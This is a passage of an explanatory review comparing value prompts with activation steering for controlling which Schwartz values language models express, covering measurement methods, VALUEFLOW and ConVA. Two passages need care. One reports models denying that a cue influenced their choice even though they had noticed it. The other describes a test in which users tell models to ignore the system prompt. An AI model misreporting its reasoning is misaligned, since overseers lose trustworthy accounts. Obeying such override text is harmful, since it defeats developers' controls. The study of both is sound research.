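# Prompts versus internal interventions for steering the values language models express

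## How a model's values are steered and measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions that have no single correct answer, and their replies favor some human values over others. Value steering means changing how much weight the replies give each value. A developer can do this by writing instructions into the prompt, the text a model receives as input, or by changing the numbers inside the model. Researchers disagree about which works better, in large part because their studies steer models in different ways and measure different things.

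Suppose a woman's family spends a week together every autumn at a religious festival that her great-grandparents also kept. This year, a course she has long wanted to take falls in that week, and she asks a chatbot what to do. One answer might open with how much the gathering means to her parents, suggest asking the school about a later date, and treat the course as something that can wait. Another might open with her plans, advise her to take the course, and offer wording for the phone call to her mother. The answers differ in which considerations come first, how much space each gets, and which takes priority if she cannot have both, though neither contains a factual error.

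In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

A model's *expressed values* are the priorities that show in its answers. Its *default values* are the ones it expresses when nobody steers it, which some papers call "baseline bias" or "intrinsic values". Defaults are usually not neutral. In *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), three models given no value instruction all leaned towards independence over security and, less strongly, towards concern for others over power.

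Saying that a model expresses a value is a claim about its text. Saying that it has the value is a much bigger claim. Psychologists usually mean by a value something tied to emotion, which motivates a person and holds from one situation to the next, and a rated answer from a chatbot establishes none of that. Comparing steering methods doesn't require settling the matter, since a developer can compare answers before and after an intervention without any theory of what lies behind them. (Whether a model that talks differently also acts differently is a further question, and there are grounds for doubt.)

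### The Schwartz values

Researchers who steer a model's values commonly take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives values from three requirements that every human group faces: meeting people's bodily needs, coordinating with one another, and ensuring the group survives. The classic version of his theory has ten values.

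| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
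| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

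The order of the rows matters because the values form a circle, with the last row next to the first. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, while those on opposite sides conflict. For example, Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that pursuing novelty tends to erode old customs, whereas keeping a tradition fits easily with conforming because both mean deferring to outside expectations. The woman with the festival and the course faces a conflict between tradition and self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the circle.

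People can hold competing values, but Schwartz (2022) points out that they pursue them in different acts and at different times, and that the trade-off between the relevant values guides each act. This is why so many steering experiments use dilemmas. If a question involves only one value, a model can favor that value without sacrificing another, so its answer reveals little about its priorities.

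The circle also implies that changing one value usually changes others. Steering a model towards tradition should also strengthen conformity and security and weaken stimulation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh steer towards only two values at a time and rely on the neighbouring values to follow. This could be a nuisance for a developer who wants more security but not more conformity. The evidence for the circle comes from surveys of people, in 67 countries by Schwartz's count, so researchers have to check whether the values a language model expresses are related in the same way.

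Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as is useful. A refined version has 19 values, and papers differ in which version they use. The refined version splits security into personal and societal security, and adds a part to universalism concerned with equality and justice, the closest thing in the scheme to what most people call fairness.

Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure these values in people. Respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). One portrait for power, reproduced in R Documentation's *Portrait Value Questionnaire*, begins "It is important to him to be rich." This indirect format helps people who have never put their values into words, since they only have to recognise themselves. The questionnaire has versions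 with 21, 40 and 57 items, and the longest can separate all 19 values.

Raw ratings can mislead, because some people rate everything highly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore average a person's ratings for each value, then centre the scores by subtracting that person's mean across all values. Suppose two people both rate tradition at 5, but the first averages 4 across all values and the second averages 5.5. Their centred scores for tradition are +1 and −0.5, so tradition is a priority for the first person but relatively minor for the second.

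### Prompts, activations and weights

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to get a probability for every possible next token. The *weights* are numbers, set during training, that determine what each layer computes. The *activations*, or hidden states, are the intermediate results, which differ with every input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods of adapting a model by what they change: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations.

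A *value prompt* is text that tells the model which value to favour. It can sit in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used short profiles which state that "you" value something, such as stimulation, and then define the term. For each question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the user, defined them, and told the model to align its advice with them. Their prompt also named relevant values that the user cared little about, so that the model would give them less weight.

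A value prompt also changes a model's activations, since everything the model computes depends on its input. With a prompt, though, the developer chooses only the words, and their effect on the activations depends on what the model learned in training about following instructions. This makes prompts convenient, since anyone can write one and use it in an ordinary chat window. It also makes them somewhat unpredictable. Ostermann and colleagues note that results can change with a prompt's phrasing and the order of its examples.

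An *internal intervention* is any change to a model's activations or weights. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly work with models whose developers have published the weights, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Han and colleagues and Liscio and colleagues steered models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. These models are small next to the leading commercial systems, and the results may not carry over to larger models.

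Fine-tuning is the usual way to change a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this takes by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each Schwartz value on pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

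*Activation steering* adds a vector, a list of numbers, to a model's hidden states while the model generates text, without changing its weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists three advantages: the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning, it takes little compute to run, and developers can combine it with a prompt. It is also easy to undo, because developers can restore the original model by no longer adding the vector.

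### Contrastive activation addition

Researchers usually add the steering vector to the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token. The stream starts as a numerical code for the token itself. Each layer uses the stream to compute an update, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens, and adds that update to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream and don't overwrite it, a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer becomes part of the input to all the later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the study by Han and colleagues, the stream has 3,584 numbers per token.

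The most widely used recipe for finding a vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Applied to tradition, it would run as follows:

1. Collect two sets of examples, one in which the text expresses tradition and one in which it does not.
2. Run both sets through the model, record the residual stream at one chosen layer, and average the recordings within each set.
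3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the *value vector*, v.
4. While the model generates an answer, add a multiple of v to the hidden state h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way.

If a model's residual stream had only two numbers, the examples that express tradition might average (2, 1) and the others (0, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0). The second number cancels out because it is the same in both averages. It might track something that all the examples have in common, such as being advice to an adult. With α = 0.5, the developer adds (1, 0) to every hidden state, so (0.5, 3) becomes (1.5, 3).

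The subtraction removes only what the two sets share on average. If the tradition examples were also longer or more formal, v would push the model towards longer or more formal text too. Panickssery and colleagues guarded against this by using each multiple-choice question twice, with a different answer letter at the end, and recording the activations at that letter. Han and colleagues used a less controlled method that is closer to ordinary use. They collected a model's replies to about 26,000 real user queries, had another model sort the replies by whether they expressed a given value, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply.

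A vector's meaning also depends on what the target value is contrasted with. Han and colleagues compared replies that express security with replies that do not. Liscio and colleagues compared texts about one value with texts about its opposite, so their vector for security points away from self-direction by construction. Both choices are reasonable, but the two vectors will probably produce somewhat different results.

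The developer still has to choose the layer and the strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, and in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights the effect peaked around layer 13. As the strength, α, grows, the behaviour shifts further, but the text eventually gets worse, as both human readers and GPT-4 noticed. Researchers therefore report both *steerability*, which is how far a method can move a model from its default in a chosen direction, and *coherence*, which is whether the steered text stays fluent, relevant and free of repetition. Han and colleagues used the largest α that lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than five points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this was 4. A stricter limit would have meant a smaller α and a weaker measured effect, so comparisons between steering vectors and prompts depend partly on how much damage the researchers accept.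 Developers can also limit when they steer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for example, do not steer on questions that involve no values.

The usual explanation for why adding a fixed vector has a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space. Older work on word vectors found something similar, where subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can work even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere, as long as it is approximately true where one intervenes. But Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) say in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that it remains unclear precisely why these methods work.

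Activation steering in this simple form dates from 2023. Researchers had already steered image generators by adding vectors, such as one for a smile, and in 2022 one group found steering vectors for language models by optimising each one separately. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (August 2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed that no optimisation was necessary. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference back in. The model then continued a hateful sentence with affection. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so CAA, introduced that December, used averages over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery and colleagues tested it on behaviours such as flattering the user and refusing requests. Researchers later applied the approach to Schwartz values.

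### Questionnaires, judges and probes

The simplest way to measure a model's expressed values is to give it a questionnaire designed for people. Han and colleagues gave their models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with the rating scale written in words, and averaged the results over three ways of phrasing the task. This method takes little effort, and its scores are on the same scale as people's scores.

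A model's answers can depend on how the questions are phrased. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) sets a minimum standard that a model's answer shouldn't change drastically when the form of a question changes but its meaning does not. Models do not always meet this standard. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes two runs with the same models under the same conditions in which a change of wording shifted the results. Some models also refuse to answer, most often on contested topics, so data is missing where values differ most.

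A model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to how it writes, even when they are stable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their free-form answers and found an average correlation of 0.09, close to zero. Contreras studied traits such as caution and wordiness, so the number doesn't transfer directly to Schwartz values, but it is a reason to read a model's free-form answers rather than rely on a questionnaire alone.

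An *LLM judge* is a second language model that scores the text of the first model's answers against written criteria. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question, while Han and colleagues had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to the same dilemma. Judges can score thousands of pieces of free-form advice more cheaply than a panel of human readers could.

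LLM judges also respond to things other than the value being measured. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists their known biases toward their own text, longer text, and whichever answer they see first. Contreras's data suggest that length can influence them strongly. LLM judges' ratings of how wordy the 25 models were correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A steering method that makes answers longer could therefore score higher with such a judge without changing the advice very much.

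A *linear probe* skips the text and takes its reading from the activations. It is a simple formula that researchers fit to texts with known value labels:

s = Wh + b

Here h is the hidden state, s is a list of scores, one per value, and fitting the probe means finding the W and b that best reproduce the labels. Liscio and colleagues used probes to follow values from one turn of a conversation to the next. Given one text that expresses a value and one that does not, their probes would rank the first higher about 82 to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is decent for something as subjective as values, but the probes still make many errors.

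A probe and a steering vector both work on the activations, so steering can raise a probe's score without changing what the model writes. In the earlier example of a model with two numbers, suppose that a probe for tradition multiplies the first number by 0.4 and ignores the second. Steering moved the state from (0.5, 3) to (1.5, 3), so the probe's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even if the answer stays exactly the same. Liscio and colleagues avoid this problem by running the finished conversation back through the model without the vector and taking the probe's reading then.

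Liscio and colleagues' probes still have a weakness because they were trained on standalone texts but applied to conversations, and nobody checked the resulting scores against human judgment. The study also reports only the gap between two opposing values, so when the gap between self-direction and security narrows, the answers may be giving more weight to security, less to self-direction, or both.

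## The case that prompts give weak control

The case against prompts starts from the values a model expresses by default. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to be a helpful and harmless assistant, in a stage called post-training. This gives the model a settled way of answering and a set of priorities. A value prompt adds a few sentences of input to a model whose weights already favour certain answers. Critics of prompting argue that post-training often affects the answers more than the prompt does, and that the prompt's effect varies with the model, the value, and whether the developer wants to strengthen or weaken that value.

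*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that when a user's wishes conflict with the model's default assistant character, "the prior often wins". It says post-training narrows a model to one generic, educated and accommodating character and leaves it poor at playing anyone else.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, also warns that models follow these prompts inconsistently, especially in long conversations, with complex instructions, or when the prompt assigns a personality. It adds that words such as "fair" and "neutral" mean different things to different people. A developer who asks for fairness might get equal shares when she meant rewards in proportion to effort. The paper recommends testing what a prompt does, since its effect may not be clear from its wording.

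### The steerability index

Any such test has to allow for where the model starts. If a model already agrees with kind statements 98% of the time, even a perfect prompt for kindness can add only two points. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed an index that takes the starting point into account. For steering towards a trait it is

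γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(p⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

Here p is the model's unsteered behaviour and p⁺ is its behaviour with the prompt. The two extremes are p̂⁺, a model that always answers in line with the trait, and p̂⁻, one that never does. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to become another. For single numbers, it is the gap between them. The index for steering away from the trait, γ⁻, has the same form with p̂⁻ as the target.

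Suppose a model agrees with a trait 80% of the time by default, 95% of the time when prompted for it, and 60% when prompted against it. Treating these as single numbers, with the extremes at 1 and 0:

γ⁺ = (0.20 − 0.05) / 1 = 0.15

γ⁻ = (0.80 − 0.60) / 1 = 0.20

By the index, the downward prompt moved the model slightly further. But the model had only 20 points of room above its default and 80 below. As a share of that room, the upward prompt did far better, covering 75% (15 of 20 points) compared with 25% (20 of 80) for the downward prompt. Miehling and colleagues call the available room the "steering capacity". Their index starts from it but divides by the full range, so it measures how far the model moved, not how close it came to the end of the range.

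Their November 2024 benchmark tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, such as agreeableness, risk-seeking and political liberalism. The system prompt told the model to abide by one or more principles, for example that it is important to do a thorough job. The researchers then showed the model a different statement, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks, and asked whether it was something the model would say. They mixed statements for and against each trait so that a tendency to say yes would not be mistaken for a value.

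The models tested had skewed defaults. Llama 3 8B, for instance, scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreeableness and 0.99 for political liberalism before any steering. Prompts also generally moved the models further down on a trait than up. With a single principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward across four groups of traits.

I would not read too much into the second finding, because the first explains a good deal of it.

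Llama 3 8B's default scores average about 0.75 over the 32 traits, so they could rise by only about 0.25 on average, and a rise of 0.22 is close to that limit. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of traits. IBM's Granite 7B is better evidence that prompts give weak control. Its default scores average about 0.68, which left plenty of room to fall, but prompts lowered them by only 0.16 and raised them by only 0.05.

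Miehling and colleagues found that more principles usually moved a model further, and that the more advanced models needed fewer of them. They also write that fine-tuning and activation steering are generally more effective than prompting, but they did not test this, and the study they cite is about machine translation.

### Naming a value

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) report a stranger result with Schwartz values in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They gave models the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and added an instruction to answer according to a named value. One item describes a person who likes thinking up new ideas, which reflects self-direction, so naming self-direction should change the answer more than naming universalism does.

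For each item, Moore and colleagues ranked 12 value words by their effect on the answer, from 0 for the weakest to 11 for the strongest. The relevant word would have ranked near 11 if the models had responded as expected, but unrelated words tended to have more influence. This held for models as large as Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, and results in Chinese and German were similar. They concluded that the models were not steerable to these values.

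However, the prompt named the value in a single word and did not define it. The ranking also ignores how far each answer could still move. If a model already says that the inventive person is like it, naming self-direction can hardly raise that answer, whereas naming an unrelated value might reverse it. Moore and colleagues caution that models may encode values in a way their test did not detect. The result is a good reason to define a value in the prompt, as later studies do, but weak evidence about what a fuller prompt can achieve.

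### VALUEFLOW

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *VALUEFLOW*. They tested whether a prompt can set how strongly a model expresses a value, as well as the direction. They gave ten models 500 questions, 100 from each of five existing collections of opinion questions and moral dilemmas. Of the 32 values they studied, 12 came from Schwartz's theory, and the rest came from moral foundations theory, which covers intuitions such as fairness and loyalty, and from lists of moral duties and human rights.

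The main type of prompt told the model that it was a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, then described the value. Kim and colleagues label these intensities +2, +1, −1 and −2. A second type showed the model three short texts that a user had supposedly written or agreed with, and the model had to infer the user's values and their strength.

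When several LLM judges rated the same texts from −10 to +10, their scores for a single text spanned 7.1 points on average. Kim and colleagues cut the spread to 2.8 points by having judges compare texts instead of rating them directly. They first built a database of reference texts with known scores for each value. To score a new answer, a judge ranked it alongside five reference texts from different parts of the scale, and did this three times with different references each time.

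A standard statistical model, Plackett–Luce, then turned the rankings into a score. It assumes that the chance of text i coming first in a group is

P(i first) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

where θ is a text's score and the sum runs over every text in the group. The same rule then applies to second place among the texts that remain, and so on. With only two texts, an answer at 5 would beat a reference at 4 about 73% of the time and a reference at 3 about 88% of the time. The reference scores are fixed, so the researchers look for the answer score that makes the observed rankings most probable. In a check with 25 human evaluators, people agreed with the method on 85% of pairs.

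The models fell into three groups.

| Steerability | Models | Response to value prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Limited shifts, especially when told to reject a value |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral 3.1 Small | Clear shifts up, moderate shifts down |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B | Large shifts in both directions |

Prompts with user texts gave the same order of models but less extreme shifts. However, the judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the strongly steerable models, and judges can favour their own text. Kim and colleagues found only modest differences between judges, but they compared them on unsteered answers.

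A prompt can seem to give weak control because the model ignores it or because the model refuses to follow it. In one example, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and asked whether to give up a luxury in order to donate to charity. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to keep the luxury and answered rudely, Phi-4 largely ignored the description and suggested splitting the money, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused the role. Across the study, refusals rose as the requested intensity became more negative. Claude Sonnet 4 refused unusually often on benevolence and universalism, while Phi-4 rarely refused. Some of Claude's apparent rigidity is therefore a reluctance to impersonate callous people, and a developer who wants a model to give tradition more weight would probably seldom encounter it.

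The effect of prompting depended on the value as well as the model. Conformity and several of the moral foundations hardly moved in either direction. Prompts could raise hedonism and most of the rights, but these were hard to lower. Security already had a high default, so most of its movement was downward. Many other values moved both ways.

A further test suggests that the prompt's wording accounts for some of this resistance. When a prompt told models to reject conformity, their answers still scored +4.7 for it. Kim and colleagues then made the prompt more specific, telling the models to reject the two parts of conformity in Schwartz's refined theory, following rules and not upsetting other people. The score fell to −1.7.

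### Asking for several values at once

Developers will often want to set several values at once. Kim and colleagues found that when two values are similar, asking for +2 on one and +1 on the other gives roughly that proportion. Opposed values are harder to control together. When a prompt told models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly.

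Control was even cruder with five values. The prompts asked for one value at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, and the researchers varied which value got which number. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Values that the prompt told the model to reject mostly moved towards neutral without becoming negative. For example, when universalism was set at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended near neutral. A strong request for universalism could also lower conformity even when the prompt asked for more conformity.

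Some of this is what Schwartz's circle would predict. Universalism and benevolence are neighbours, so a person who is devoted to humanity and strongly rejects the welfare of friends would be unusual, and a model that has learned from human writing may have few examples to draw on. The prompt may be failing partly because the request is odd. Even so, a developer cannot treat the numbers in a value prompt as independent dials, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that exact control of intensity often fails for negative targets and combinations. (They also found that the effect of a single value prompt fades over a long conversation.)

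None of this shows that internal interventions would do better. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report testing two of them on Qwen3-32B. The first was persona vectors, a close relative of CAA, which they adapted to Schwartz values and applied at strengths from −10 to +10. Some values shifted, but control remained limited even at the most effective strengths. The second used a small trained network to convert a numerical representation of a value into extra input or a bias inside the model, and it had a weak effect. These tests covered one model and two fairly simple methods, so they do not settle the comparison, but they do weaken any argument that vectors must work better because prompts are limited. Han and colleagues likewise found that steering vectors had less effect on values that already scored high by default, so limited room to increase a value is not a problem only for prompts.

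### Prompts that push the wrong way

A prompt can also do the opposite of what its author wanted. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) looked for this by asking each question with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the matching cue towards option B. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a survey result or the user's own preference. They tested models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

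The study used three sets of questions. In the triage set, the model chose which of two groups of people to save. The other two came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral choices. The cues in the prompts shifted the model's choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, several times more than the variation between repeated runs.

Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% in the triage set and 10.5% in BBQ went in the opposite direction to the one intended. This rate was about three in four on both sets for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but close to zero for DeepSeek. In a smaller trial about visa applications, GPT-5.2 chose a queue of applicants with ties to a Christian parish 89% of the time, but 11% of the time after a note that the office had usually prioritised that group.

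The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation for the backfires. It often mentioned discrimination or bias when a cue backfired, as though the model had noticed an improper request and overcorrected. In 78% of backfires, the model identified the cue when Blandfort and colleagues asked afterwards, but denied that it had affected its choice. Asking a model whether a prompt worked therefore can't replace measuring the prompt's effect.

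These cues mostly asked a model to favour a demographic group, which is very different from asking it to favour a value. The cues in DailyDilemmas are closer to value prompts. In a dilemma about whether an injured footballer should play, for example, one cue told the model that the user preferred the option that prioritises courage. Only 0.2% of significant effects went the wrong way. More often, the cues failed by having no effect. When a model had initially chosen against the named value, the cue changed its choice about 25% of the time. These cues were passing remarks rather than firm instructions, so that figure probably understates what a proper value prompt can do.

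The audit also found that a model's default preference only partly explains why it is easier to steer in one direction than the other, so a developer cannot predict steerability from the default alone. Blandfort and colleagues measure each shift in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the model in the earlier example moved 1.56 upward (from 80% to 95%) and 0.98 downward (from 80% to 60%), whereas the steerability index ranks the downward shift as larger. Across all three sets of questions, the strength of a model's default preference explained only about 16% of the variation in asymmetry. In the triage set, 44% of the cases with no detectable default preference were still easier to push one way than the other.

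### Models that follow value prompts

An obvious objection to the critics is that some models do follow value prompts. Four of the ten models in VALUEFLOW moved a long way in both directions, even though their developers had post-trained them too. If post-training made prompts weak in general, those four should have stayed near their defaults.

Tests on newer models add to the evidence that prompts can steer the values models express. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten Schwartz values on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, placing an explicit instruction to favour one value before a question that involved a conflict of values. The target value came first in all 20 cases, including those for power and hedonism, which the models ranked low by default. In another test, ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answered from the perspective of someone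 for or against a value. Expression of the value rose and fell as intended in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

GPT-5.2, which appears in both this study and the audit, often went against a passing hint to favour one group of people but reliably followed a direct instruction to favour a value. The tasks differ too much to isolate the cause, but the kind of prompt seems to matter a great deal, so results from one kind should not be assumed to apply to others.

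Differences between developers also seem to matter. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared prompts that favoured government power with prompts that favoured individual rights. Gemma 3 27B shifted a lot in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages, which fits their places in VALUEFLOW. Models from the same family tended to behave alike regardless of size. The study treats large shifts as a sign that a model is open to manipulation, so a developer might limit them on purpose as a safeguard, even if that gives people writing prompts less control.

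The 20 out of 20 result comes from an easier test than the one Kim and colleagues set. It shows that an instruction can put a chosen value at the top, but a developer may want security to count for somewhat more while fairness stays where it was. A prompt that makes security the first priority in every answer would pass the easier test but fail the one Kim and colleagues set.

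## The case for acting on internal representations

Supporters of internal interventions think activation steering can control values more finely than prompts did in VALUEFLOW. A value prompt works only if the model interprets the request correctly and follows it, whereas a value vector changes the hidden states directly.

In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on representation engineering and concluded that it tends to control behaviour more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning. The comparison probably overstates steering's advantage, since researchers who introduce a steering method usually also choose the prompts they test it against.

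### Why a vector might work better than a prompt

A word like "fair" in a prompt is ambiguous. A vector avoids this problem because the examples used to build it determine its meaning, and the developer can read those examples before using it.

This independence from instructions is only partial, because researchers often use prompts to produce the examples. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models by having each model write answers with and without each trait. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" answers, the method gave no vector for that trait in that model.

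The directions seem to form before a model learns to follow instructions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. So post-training may change how a model responds to a value prompt without removing the directions that a vector relies on. However, the paper studied traits such as rudeness and flattery, and Schwartz values could behave differently.

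The strength of a vector can also be set as a number, whereas a prompt can only describe strength in words like "slightly" and "strongly". In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a chat interface that represents a preference for budget or luxury restaurants as a percentage.

However, steering strength doesn't measure how much the output changes. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that layers differ so much in scale that the best strength could be as high as 60,000 units, far outside the range most researchers try. Moskvoretskii and colleagues account for this by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical hidden-state size at each layer. Even then, the same strength can have very different effects. In Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues found that their strongest setting raised scores for 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, by an average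 of 21 points out of 100, but raised scores for nine traits that help with completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, by only 4. Those nine already scored at least 70 without steering, so they had less room to increase, which explains part of the difference.

Steering vectors can interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, adding both vectors at full strength. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each vector was added alone.

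Another argument is that a vector acts on every token. The developer adds it at each step, so it is applied as strongly to the last sentence as to the first. A value prompt usually comes before the answer, and its influence on later sentences depends on how much the model still draws on it.

Steering every token equally hard may not be the best approach, though. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompts strongly affect the hidden states of some tokens and barely affect others. Uniform steering can also damage the text. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language at full strength raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, from 23.0 to 48.6 and made the answers more repetitive. A selective version that steered far less raised it only to 27.2, and a prompt raised it to 24.1.

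The best evidence for steering vectors comes from cases where someone else's prompt opposes the intended behaviour. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used either a system prompt or a steering vector to try to stop models from showing 20 simple behaviours, while the user told the model to ignore the system prompt. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of compliance, fluency and relevance. With Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.734 and a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275. The prompt's score fell steadily as model size increased. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

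Without such an attack, the prompt did better than the vector, scoring 1.258 to 1.031 on the same model in a separate test of keeping a topic out of an answer. So the case for vectors is much stronger when a developer expects users to resist the steering. Similarly, *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that a vector could often make a model write in one programming language when the prompt asked for another, though it worked less well for rarely used code libraries.

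### How ConVA finds a value vector

None of those experiments steered values, but Jin, Li and colleagues steered all ten classic Schwartz values in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (July 2025). Their method, ConVA, tries to fix two faults of simpler steering, which can use vectors that capture the wrong concept and interventions that damage the model.

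Example sentences can introduce an unintended concept into a steering vector. When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for sentences in favour of security and sentences against it, the first set was full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", while the second was about individuals and policies. Only three words were among the 25 most frequent in both sets. A vector built from these sentences would point partly towards computers and banking, so a model steered with it might bring up passwords when someone asks whether to leave a steady job.

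To prevent this, they had GPT-4o write the positive texts first and then a counterpart for each, with the same situation and sentence structure but the character doing the opposite. For tradition, one text might describe a woman who skips a course to attend her family's festival because the gathering matters to her. In the counterpart, she would skip the festival to take the course because her studies matter to her. GPT-4o also had to justify the character's choice in the counterpart so that it would not read as a story about bad behaviour.

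Each value had 100 such pairs. The two sets for security now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the words that still differed included "safe" in one set and "unpredictability" in the other. Three people checked a sample of 200 texts across the ten values and judged between 95% and 99% suitable.

Jin and colleagues then ran the texts through the model and trained a linear classifier, a kind of linear probe, to tell the two sets apart at each layer. Writing e for a hidden state, the classifier gives the probability that e comes from a text expressing the value:

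P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Training finds the w and b that bring P close to 1 for the positive texts and close to 0 for their counterparts. The hidden states with P = 0.5 form a flat boundary between the two sets, and w is the boundary's normal, meaning that it points straight across at a right angle. Moving along w therefore raises P by the shortest route. The value vector is w scaled to length 1:

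v = w / |w|

As a check, they looked up which words each vector makes more likely in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tradition vector gave "reverence" and "preserving". The security vector gave "security", "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing", which may be a trace of the digital sense they were trying to remove.

### The smallest push and the gate

CAA adds the same multiple of its vector to every hidden state, whereas ConVA adjusts the amount for each one. The developer chooses a target probability, P₀, and ConVA finds the smallest amount, ε, that makes the classifier's probability at least P₀.

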